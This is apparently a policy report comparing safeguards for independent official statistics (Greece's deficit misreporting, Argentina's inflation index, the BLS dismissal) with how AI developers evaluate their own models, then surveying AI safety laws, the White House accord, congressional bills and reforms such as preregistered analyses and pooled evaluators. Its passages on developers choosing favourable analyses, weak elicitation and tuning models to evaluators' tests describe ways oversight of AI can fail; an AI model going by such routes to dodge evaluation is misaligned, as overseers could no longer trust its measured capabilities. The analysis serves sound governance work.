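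The most basic protection is to let statisticians choose their own methods. Under the European code, the head of a national statistics office has sole responsibility for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. A minister may ask for a new statistic but may not decide how it is calculated. An EU regulation of 2009 weakened this principle by defining independence "without prejudice" to national institutions and budgets, which left governments some room to interfere. The EU deleted that clause in 2015 and told the heads of statistics offices not to seek or take instructions from any government.

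Fixed release dates prevent a government from holding back bad news until after an election. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces the dates of its monthly jobs report well in advance.

Ministers like to see figures early so they can prepare a response, but early access also gives them time to pressure statisticians, and the figures can leak. Until July 2017, British ministers and officials could see many figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) a day ahead. The economist Alexander Kurov and his colleagues found that before these figures came out, the pound tended to move in the direction that the figures later justified, and that this stopped once the ONS ended early access. In the United States, the president still receives the main economic figures before publication, but officials cannot comment until after the release.

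Agencies also publish their revisions. A first estimate usually relies on incomplete data, so statisticians update it on a known schedule and explain what changed. This makes it harder for a government to quietly replace an inconvenient number.

A chief statistician also needs some security against dismissal. EU law requires governments to appoint these officials on professional criteria alone and to specify in advance the grounds for removing them. Those grounds may not include anything that compromises their independence. American law offers less protection, because the president can remove the BLS commissioner before the four-year term ends.

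The European code also requires statistical offices to issue their figures separately from political statements, and allows them to publicly criticise anyone who misuses the figures. In 2017 the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, David Norgrove, told the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, that his claim that the UK would regain £350 million a week by leaving the EU was "a clear misuse of official statistics".

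Finally, an outside body may check the agency's work. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, examines the deficit figures that member states send it. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation examines the Office for National Statistics, though the UK Statistics Authority oversees both.

### Greece and the 3% limit

Long before its debt crisis, Greece needed a deficit below 3% of GDP to join the euro in 2001, and it reported one below 2% for 1999. In 2004, three years after Greece joined, Eurostat reviewed the figures and put the 1999 deficit at 3.4%. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for stronger powers to inspect national accounts, but member states agreed to only a limited version.

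Greece sent Eurostat different sets of figures on 2 and 21 October 2009, before and after an election. The new government raised the forecast of the 2009 deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. Further revisions followed for more than a year.

| Date | Greek deficit for 2009, as % of GDP | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2009 election | 3.7 | Government forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
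| January 2010 | 12¾ | Estimate, not validated |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | Published by Eurostat with a reservation |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Validated by Eurostat |

The first and last figures differed by more than €27 billion, but not all of the difference was due to dishonesty. The first figure was a forecast made before the year ended, and the deficit grew as the recession reduced tax revenue. The revision for 2008 is better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Greece raised its reported deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% between the two October reports.

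The Commission investigated and published its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) in January. EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010) quotes the report's finding of "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009". The October changes stood out because, according to an annex, *Methodological issues* (2010), the previous year's budget balance is quite stable in most member states, although countries regularly make some revisions in October.

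Eurostat had suspected a problem but could do little. It had expressed a general reservation about the Greek data because of "significant uncertainties", according to an EU decision published on EUR-Lex. A reservation warns readers, but it does not let Eurostat inspect a ministry's accounts. In February 2010 the Commission began legal proceedings against Greece over its duty to report reliable statistics, according to European Sources Online. In April, when MNI (2010), a financial news agency, reported the figure of 13.6%, an EU official said that the numbers still excluded swaps Greece had arranged with Goldman Sachs to conceal some of its debt.

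In July 2010 the EU gave Eurostat wider powers to examine the accounts of government bodies when it seriously doubts a country's figures. That October, Eurostat (2010) left Greece out of its regular deficit release while it checked the public accounts with Greece's statistics office and Court of Auditors. Greece sent new figures on 10 November, after a visit from Eurostat's experts, according to the Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011). The new deficit was 15.4%, partly because Greek statisticians now counted several loss-making public companies as part of the government. On 16 November the Eurogroup (2010), the group of euro area finance ministers, described the method as "fully in line with European standards".

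Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro country for misrepresenting its deficit or debt. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 over health spending in the Valencia region, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. These fines are tiny compared with either country's budget, but the rule makes misreporting an offence whatever the true deficit is.

### The statistician who corrected the figure

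Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became head of Greece's new statistics office, ELSTAT, in 2010. ELSTAT published the 15.4% deficit figure under his leadership. His accusers said he had inflated it and pushed Greece deeper into austerity.

The timing makes that accusation hard to believe. Greece had accepted its rescue loans and their conditions in May 2010, when the published deficit for 2009 was already 13.6%, and the correction came six months later. MNI reported that the new figure made the government unlikely to reach its deficit target for 2010. But Eurostat had validated the figure, and later revisions have kept the 2009 deficit above 15%.

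Greek authorities opened a criminal investigation of Georgiou in September 2011 and charged him in 2013. Judges cleared him three times of the central accusation, that he had inflated the deficit, the last time in 2019 (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*).

A second case concerned Georgiou's decision to publish the corrected figures in 2010 without asking ELSTAT's board to vote on them. He was following the European code, which gives that decision to the head of the office alone, so a board majority cannot vote to lower the reported deficit.

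Three judges unanimously acquitted Georgiou of breach of duty in December 2016. Another court retried him in 2017, convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) calls this a "double jeopardy trial". Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018.

He was also convicted of "simple slander", which in Greek law can mean damaging someone's reputation with a true statement. In May 2023, the Supreme Court annulled an appeal ruling against him in that case, according to Amstat News (2023), the association's magazine.

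Outside pressure eventually reopened the breach of duty case. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial. Greece challenged the ruling in June but withdrew the challenge in July. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to reconsider the conviction, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed in its *ISI Statement on the Reopening of the Case Against Andreas Georgiou* (2025). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reports that the court annulled the conviction in September 2026, ending a prosecution that had lasted 15 years.

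O'Hanlon criticizes the European institutions that had relied on Georgiou's figures. Eurostat and the IMF did not vigorously challenge the Greek authorities in public, and European statistical officials were reluctant to comment on an "internal Greek judicial matter". Nobody spoke for the European system when Greek courts misread the rule on who decides. Georgiou had no guarantee that anyone would pay his legal costs, so he depended on donations and lawyers who worked for free. O'Hanlon wants full legal indemnity for chief statisticians and an EU body that can investigate such cases inside member states.

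### Argentina's two inflation rates

After its default in 2001, Argentina had a large amount of peso debt linked to the consumer price index. The amount it owed rose with the index, so lower official inflation saved the government money.

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index at the national statistics office, INDEC. Officials had pressed her to change her methods and to reveal the confidential names of the shops where INDEC collected prices. By her account, prices had risen about 2% that January, but INDEC published 1.1%.

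Other people could still check prices in the shops. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from a large supermarket's website in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. His indexes were close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, he found inflation of about 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%. One supermarket cannot represent everything people buy, but the close match in the other four countries makes it unlikely that his method caused the gap.

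In 2011 Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, fined private consultancies 500,000 pesos each (about $120,000 at the time) for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began to publish an average of the consultancies' estimates under their own names.

| Year | Official inflation | Average published by members of Congress |
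|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.4% |

Over these three years, official prices rose by 35%, while the members' figures imply 98%. A bond principal of 1,000 pesos would have grown to about 1,350 pesos on the official index and 1,980 on the members' figures, so the holder would have lost about a third of what was due.

Private economists noticed inaccuracies in Argentina's data within months of Bevacqua's removal. The IMF censured Argentina six years after the removal, in February 2013, its first censure of any country over inaccurate data. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had replaced INDEC's leadership and introduced a new index.

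Argentina had also issued securities that paid out only if annual economic growth passed a threshold, about 3.2% for 2013. The old series indicated growth of around 4.9% that year. In 2014 INDEC changed the base year of its calculation, which put growth at 3.0%, and the government paid nothing. Updating a base year is normal statistical practice, and the old series was suspect. But the holders argued that the contract required Argentina to adjust the threshold to match, and in 2023 the High Court in London agreed and awarded them about €1.3 billion. Critics of an AI developer that redefines its baseline have no such contract to enforce in court.

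### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and accused her of manipulating the report. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that he had no evidence.

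The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the revisions for ordinary reasons. It asks a large sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls. Some reply late, so the bureau revises each month's figure twice as more answers arrive. Once a year it corrects the totals using unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner normally doesn't see them until they are finished.

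Trump treated the revisions as a sign of dishonesty, though agencies publish them so that people can see how the numbers change. His reaction could make other agencies reluctant to correct their own numbers.

McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, ran the bureau after her dismissal. In September 2025 it published a preliminary estimate that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March than previously reported. Staff were evidently still willing to release large downward revisions, but this one mostly concerned the period before Trump took office, which made it less awkward for him.

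Trump's first nominee for commissioner was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau. Trump withdrew the nomination within two months. In January 2026 he posted a chart containing unpublished jobs data the evening before the official release. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent.

His second nominee, Brett Matsumoto, was an inflation expert who had worked at the BLS since 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Mutikani writes that Matsumoto's appointment could ease concerns about trust in the bureau.

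An experienced insider is a reassuring choice, but the dismissal may still affect statisticians' work. They often have to choose between two defensible methods, and they now know that a commissioner whose figures disappointed the president was dismissed. That could bias their choices without any order from the White House, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

### How the errors came out

| Country | Protections that failed | How outsiders learned of the problem |
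|---|---|---|
| Greece | Control of method before 2010; an outside checker without enough power; legal safety for the chief statistician | A new government revised the figures, then Eurostat checked the accounts |
| Argentina | Control of method; secure tenure; freedom to publish other estimates | Former staff, private economists and prices on a supermarket's website |
| United States | Secure tenure; limits on early access | No evidence of manipulation; the dismissal and the early post were public |

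In Greece and Argentina, people found the errors by using evidence that the government did not fully control. Argentine shops displayed their prices, so private economists could build their own price index. Greece's accounts were inside the government, so outsiders could not determine the true deficit until Eurostat gained access to them. A developer's data on its own research speed resembles the Greek accounts because competitors and academics cannot collect it themselves.

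The Greek correction also depended on political luck, because the incoming government could blame its predecessor for the bad numbers. AI companies rarely change leadership so completely, and a new chief executive would inherit the same products and investors.

### Comparing agencies with developers' evaluation teams

| Protection | Statistical agencies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of method | Chief statistician decides, under EU law | Staff choose tests; leaders can change thresholds |
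| Release dates | Fixed in advance | Usually tied to a product launch; Anthropic also reports every three to six months |
| Early access | Few or no officials | Executives see results and act on them |
| Revisions | Routine, with explanations | No common schedule |
| Secure tenure | Legal limits on dismissal in the EU | At OpenAI, leadership appoints advisory group members for one year |
| Separation from policy | Figures separate from political statements | Results and decisions often in one document |
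| Outside regulator | Eurostat; Office for Statistics Regulation | Evaluators whom developers invite |

Perhaps the largest difference is who controls the method, because Anthropic's chief executive has a say in both the thresholds and the decisions about whether they have been met. Statistics offices also change definitions, but they often publish the old and new series side by side for a time, so readers can see how much of a change in the figures comes from the new definition. When Anthropic redefined its automated-research threshold in July 2026, outsiders could only guess whether the old wording would have led to a different answer.

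Anthropic has made a co-founder its Responsible Scaling Officer, and colleagues would probably find a co-founder harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But a co-founder presumably also owns a large stake in the company, and so has a financial interest in the results, while a chief statistician's salary doesn't depend on the inflation rate.

Fixed dates would be awkward for tests of new models, because nobody knows exactly when a model will be ready. They suit periodic measurements better, such as Anthropic's estimate of its research acceleration. The schedule for that estimate already limits how long the company can wait, though its three-month window leaves more freedom than a statistics office has.

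Developers cannot copy the limits on early access, because a chief executive has to act quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous. But executives who see a preliminary score could influence staff who are still deciding which runs to exclude or which baseline to use. In a statistics office, officials with early access normally receive the finished figure, when it is too late to influence those choices.

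Official statisticians also publish margins of error with their estimates, something AI developers often do not do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July 2025, with a margin of error of more than 100,000 in either direction, so the true change could have been a small loss. If Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had included a margin of error, readers would have seen at once how close its estimate was to a doubling.

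Separating measurement from policy does not guarantee that anyone will act on a figure. In November 2003, EU finance ministers suspended the deficit procedure against France and Germany, although both countries had reported deficits above 3%. But people could see that the decision was political, because the ministers had not produced the numbers themselves. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.3-Codex contained the test scores, the finding based on them and the company's narrow reading of its own safeguards, which made it harder for readers to distinguish measurement from policy.

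The outside evaluator METR is in a similar position to Eurostat before 2010. It can publicly doubt a developer's conclusion, as it did with Anthropic's February risk report, but it has no right to inspect the developer's records. Eurostat could at least leave Greece's figures out of its own release until it was satisfied with them, whereas METR cannot stop a developer from publishing a finding or releasing a model.

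### Where the comparison breaks down

Statistics offices are public bodies with legal rights to collect data, and their main methods change slowly. Economists disagree about how to adjust a price index when phones improve, but they broadly agree on what inflation means. AI evaluators have no such agreement on what counts as a dangerous capability, and their tests can go out of date within months. A rule giving a chief evaluator full control of the method would remove some commercial pressure, but the evaluator might still choose a bad test.

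Independence has not prevented ordinary measurement failures in official statistics. In October 2023, with no interference from ministers, the UK's Office for National Statistics suspended its main unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its survey.

Statistical agencies also publish the same measures every month, which makes odd results easier to notice. A capability threshold may be crossed only once, with no earlier crossings to compare it with. Research acceleration is closer to an economic statistic because a developer can measure it repeatedly with a similar method.

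Formal independence helped protect Georgiou's deficit figure, but it did not protect him from prosecution, even though European law supported him. Greek courts could punish him without changing the figure because Eurostat had checked the accounts and validated the result. An AI company that dismissed its chief evaluator over an unwelcome finding would usually still own the data, the tests and the model, and could ask the next evaluator to measure again.

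## What does the law require, and what reforms are proposed?

Before 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California has since made frameworks legally binding, and New York will do the same in January 2027. The European Union can now fine developers that fail to assess their most powerful models properly.

AI safety laws can impose four duties on a developer: to publish a framework, to follow it, to report results truthfully, and to let outsiders test its models. Legislators have done much more to require the first two than the last. A company can therefore be legally bound by its safety commitments and still make the measurements that determine when they apply.

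### California and New York

California's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most capable models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define capability thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. The state sets no thresholds or tests of its own, so if a company's framework lets its chief executive make the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold, the company complies by following that process.

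Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the developer must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". A developer that used none therefore only has to disclose that fact.

An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They would have covered only whether a developer complied with its own safety protocols. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

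SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban clearly covers an invented score. It would be much harder to use against an analyst who picks the lowest of five defensible estimates and sincerely believes it, or against Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's central estimate. Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

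Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The best-known complaint, about OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, has not led to a public ruling.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

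New York's choice of regulator may matter more than the size of its fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's Department of Financial Services as having broad power to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that calculate their own risk. It could perhaps require developers to keep records of discarded runs and alternative analyses, but it has not yet shown how it will use its powers.

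Illinois has also enacted a law centered on transparency, frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure has helped critics of GPT-5.3-Codex, who built their case largely from OpenAI's own system card, but it helps only with choices that the developer writes down.

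### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to fine developers only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

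Under the safety and security chapter, independent external evaluators must test the model for each serious risk, in addition to the developer's own evaluations. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to their tests.

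One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer shows this partly with benchmark scores, and it normally runs those benchmarks itself. A low score on its own tests can therefore exempt the model from the outside evaluation that would check whether the score is too low.

The other exception applies if the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and fails to find one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer whose terms put evaluators off may end up with more freedom.

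The developer usually chooses the evaluator. Under the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate a serious risk. A developer that refuses access can be fined. Of the powers in these three jurisdictions' rules, the Commission's power to evaluate models most resembles Eurostat's right to examine a government's accounts.

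| Duty | California (since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | EU (fines since August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Send it to the Commission; publish a summary where necessary |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories of the code |
| Report truthfully | Ban on misleading statements, with a good-faith exception | Similar to California | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
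| Admit outside evaluators | No, but disclose any involvement | No | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

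The government already had some capacity to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to its parent agency, NIST. Some covered unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide a model's abilities.

The arrangement has been less voluntary than the order suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

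The public does not know what standard the government applies, so outsiders who cannot check a developer's measurement cannot check the government's either. In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and would share the details only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected. Secrecy may be reasonable for test questions about weapons, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who decides and on what grounds.

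The White House then negotiated a broader set of promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

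The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for an auditor to finish.

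Each company hires its own auditor under the accord, and no public body licenses the auditors. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm for a narrow review. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a stricter rule.

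The companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments from 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some companies with low scores may have done more than they disclosed.

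### The bills in Congress

Three serious bills would replace these promises with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who would do the testing.

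The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan draft in June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The version introduced on 23 July required independent audits and set duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on "independent verification organisations", which also appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft.

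Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also uses independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and argued that the law should require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

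How well either bill works depends heavily on who selects and pays these organisations. If a developer can pick one from an approved list and pay its fee, the arrangement will closely resemble the ordinary audit system in Gujarat, where certified firms competed for the factories' business. Licensing removes the worst evaluators but gives the others little reason to be strict.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Developers would have no say in choosing the evaluators and would not pay them directly. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry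 gets to police itself". The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which the events of June gave Anthropic good reason to fear. But most thresholds are meant to give warning before danger is imminent, so a model could cross one before the government had grounds to block it.

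| Proposal or arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, formally voluntary | Government | Nobody under the order, though the government has used export controls |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by the company | Only the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Government |
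| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | Evaluators without a licence | Government, after convincing a court |

### Fixing the analysis before the test

Some reforms need no new law. A developer that runs several defensible analyses and reports the one it prefers can miss a threshold crossing far more often than chance would explain. It could commit to one analysis by writing down beforehand which tasks count, how many attempts the model gets, how to treat crashed runs and which result would count as crossing the threshold.

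Medical researchers adopted this practice around 2000, when they began to register trials publicly before running them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US government institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Registration may not explain the whole drop, because new treatments also had to compete with better existing care. Still, a drop this large suggests that researchers had previously had a lot of freedom to find the result they hoped for.

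Writing a plan takes little work, and the developer can keep the tasks secret. It could deposit the plan with an outside evaluator, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code the developer can later use to prove that nobody has altered the text.

The main objection is that plans go out of date. Anthropic gave up its fixed tests in 2024 partly for this reason, and a team that discovers a new danger halfway through testing should be free to investigate it. A developer could allow changes but publish results under both the original and revised plans, so readers could see how much the change affected the result.

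The plan itself can also be biased. Staff who know how the previous model scored can guess which rules will keep the next one under the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes letting auditors define the metrics and criteria instead of approving those the company has chosen. No plan fully solves the problem of elicitation, however, because a tired team can make every attempt the plan requires, for example 250, without looking for a better prompt.

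### Separating evaluators from the release decision

An executive who wants to ship a product can influence a result by asking for one more check of an alarming score. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues for an internal audit team independent of senior management that reports to the board. The staff who run the tests could have the same independence. They would give executives results only once they were final, as government statisticians do with ministers, and only the board could dismiss the head of the testing team.

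The accord's internal safety teams and board committees are a small step in this direction. Brundage and colleagues also propose that boards receive full, unredacted audit reports, so that directors do not have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

An evaluation team kept separate from the people who trained a model may produce a lower score, because the training staff often know best how to get the model to perform well. The developer could require those staff to help elicit the model's best performance but exclude them from analyzing the results. Even then, everyone would still work for the same company and might own its shares. A board can protect the team from pressure by the chief executive, but not from the board's own wish for the company to succeed.

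### Making a positive finding less costly

The less a finding would cost a developer, the less reason the developer has to avoid it. Suppose that declaring that a threshold had been reached would cost a company $500 million in delays, and that a regulator would have a 10% chance of proving that the company had wrongly denied it. Considering money alone, the company would be better off declaring it only if the penalty for denying it were above $5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, but at the same 10% chance, that would outweigh the cost of the finding only if the cost were less than $150 million.

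Companies also care about lawsuits, their reputation and what their staff think of them, so the calculation makes them look worse than they are. But it shows how large a fine would have to be to outweigh an expensive finding, and why reducing the expense may be easier.

One way is to phase in the consequences of a positive finding. Google's alert thresholds let it start preparing before a model reaches the critical level, and OpenAI had most of its biological safeguards ready before it needed them. If governments required basic protections for every large model, a positive finding would add fewer new obligations for the developer.

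The objection is that a finding can become cheap because it requires very little, as happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A law could instead slow the whole industry, because much of the harm to a company that pauses comes from rivals that don't. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. If everyone had to slow down, a company would lose less by admitting that it was moving too fast. But limiting the growth of capabilities requires a reliable measure of that growth, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with technical assumptions. Inputs such as computing power would be much easier to check.

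Liability makes a false negative more expensive for the developer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, regardless of the developer's test results. Insurers would then have their own reasons to want accurate measurements. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. But liability is a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

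### Assigning evaluators from a common pool

Developers currently invite their evaluators, who may hesitate to offend them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims rely on the companies' own tests or on "company-selected vendors". A levy on developers could pay for this body. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion in annual AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August.

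The pool would also have to assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat, because developers could otherwise look for lenient ones. This would be harder than arranging the funding. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing.

They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That board sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them, and a fee on listed companies pays for most of its work. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI version would help expose careless evaluators after the fact, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please the developers who choose and pay them.

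A shortage of expertise is probably the biggest obstacle to reform. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Perhaps a dozen organisations are capable of the work, and some of them are specialised, so a pool of evaluators would offer few choices for any one assignment.

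Developers would object that an evaluator who visits Anthropic one year and OpenAI the next might carry secrets between them. Financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality duties and separate teams, but separate teams are difficult for an organisation of 35 people. The pool's funders could also gain control of it. If six companies provide all its money, they will want seats on its board, and whoever controls the assignments can quietly favour the most lenient evaluators.

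### A crash-test body for AI

Even honest developers often run the same benchmark in different ways. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems. OpenAI used 477 of them, while Google used all 500, as did Anthropic in most releases. A model that solved 400 of the 477 would score 84%, but its score on all 500 could be from 80% to 85%. Anthropic averaged its results over 25 trials for one model and over five for a later one.

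A shared body could run each test the same way for every developer. Euro NCAP has done this for car safety since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The organisation has updated the tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. An AI equivalent could receive a model a week or more before release, test it with both standard tools and the developer's own, and publish both scores. It could keep the questions private so that nobody could train on them.

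A testing programme modelled on Euro NCAP would probably have to be compulsory for the most important tests of dangerous capabilities. Carmakers take part in Euro NCAP voluntarily because a good rating sells cars. AI developers have a much weaker incentive to take part in dangerous-capability tests, and sometimes have a reason to avoid them, because a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge brings extra duties and attracts few customers.

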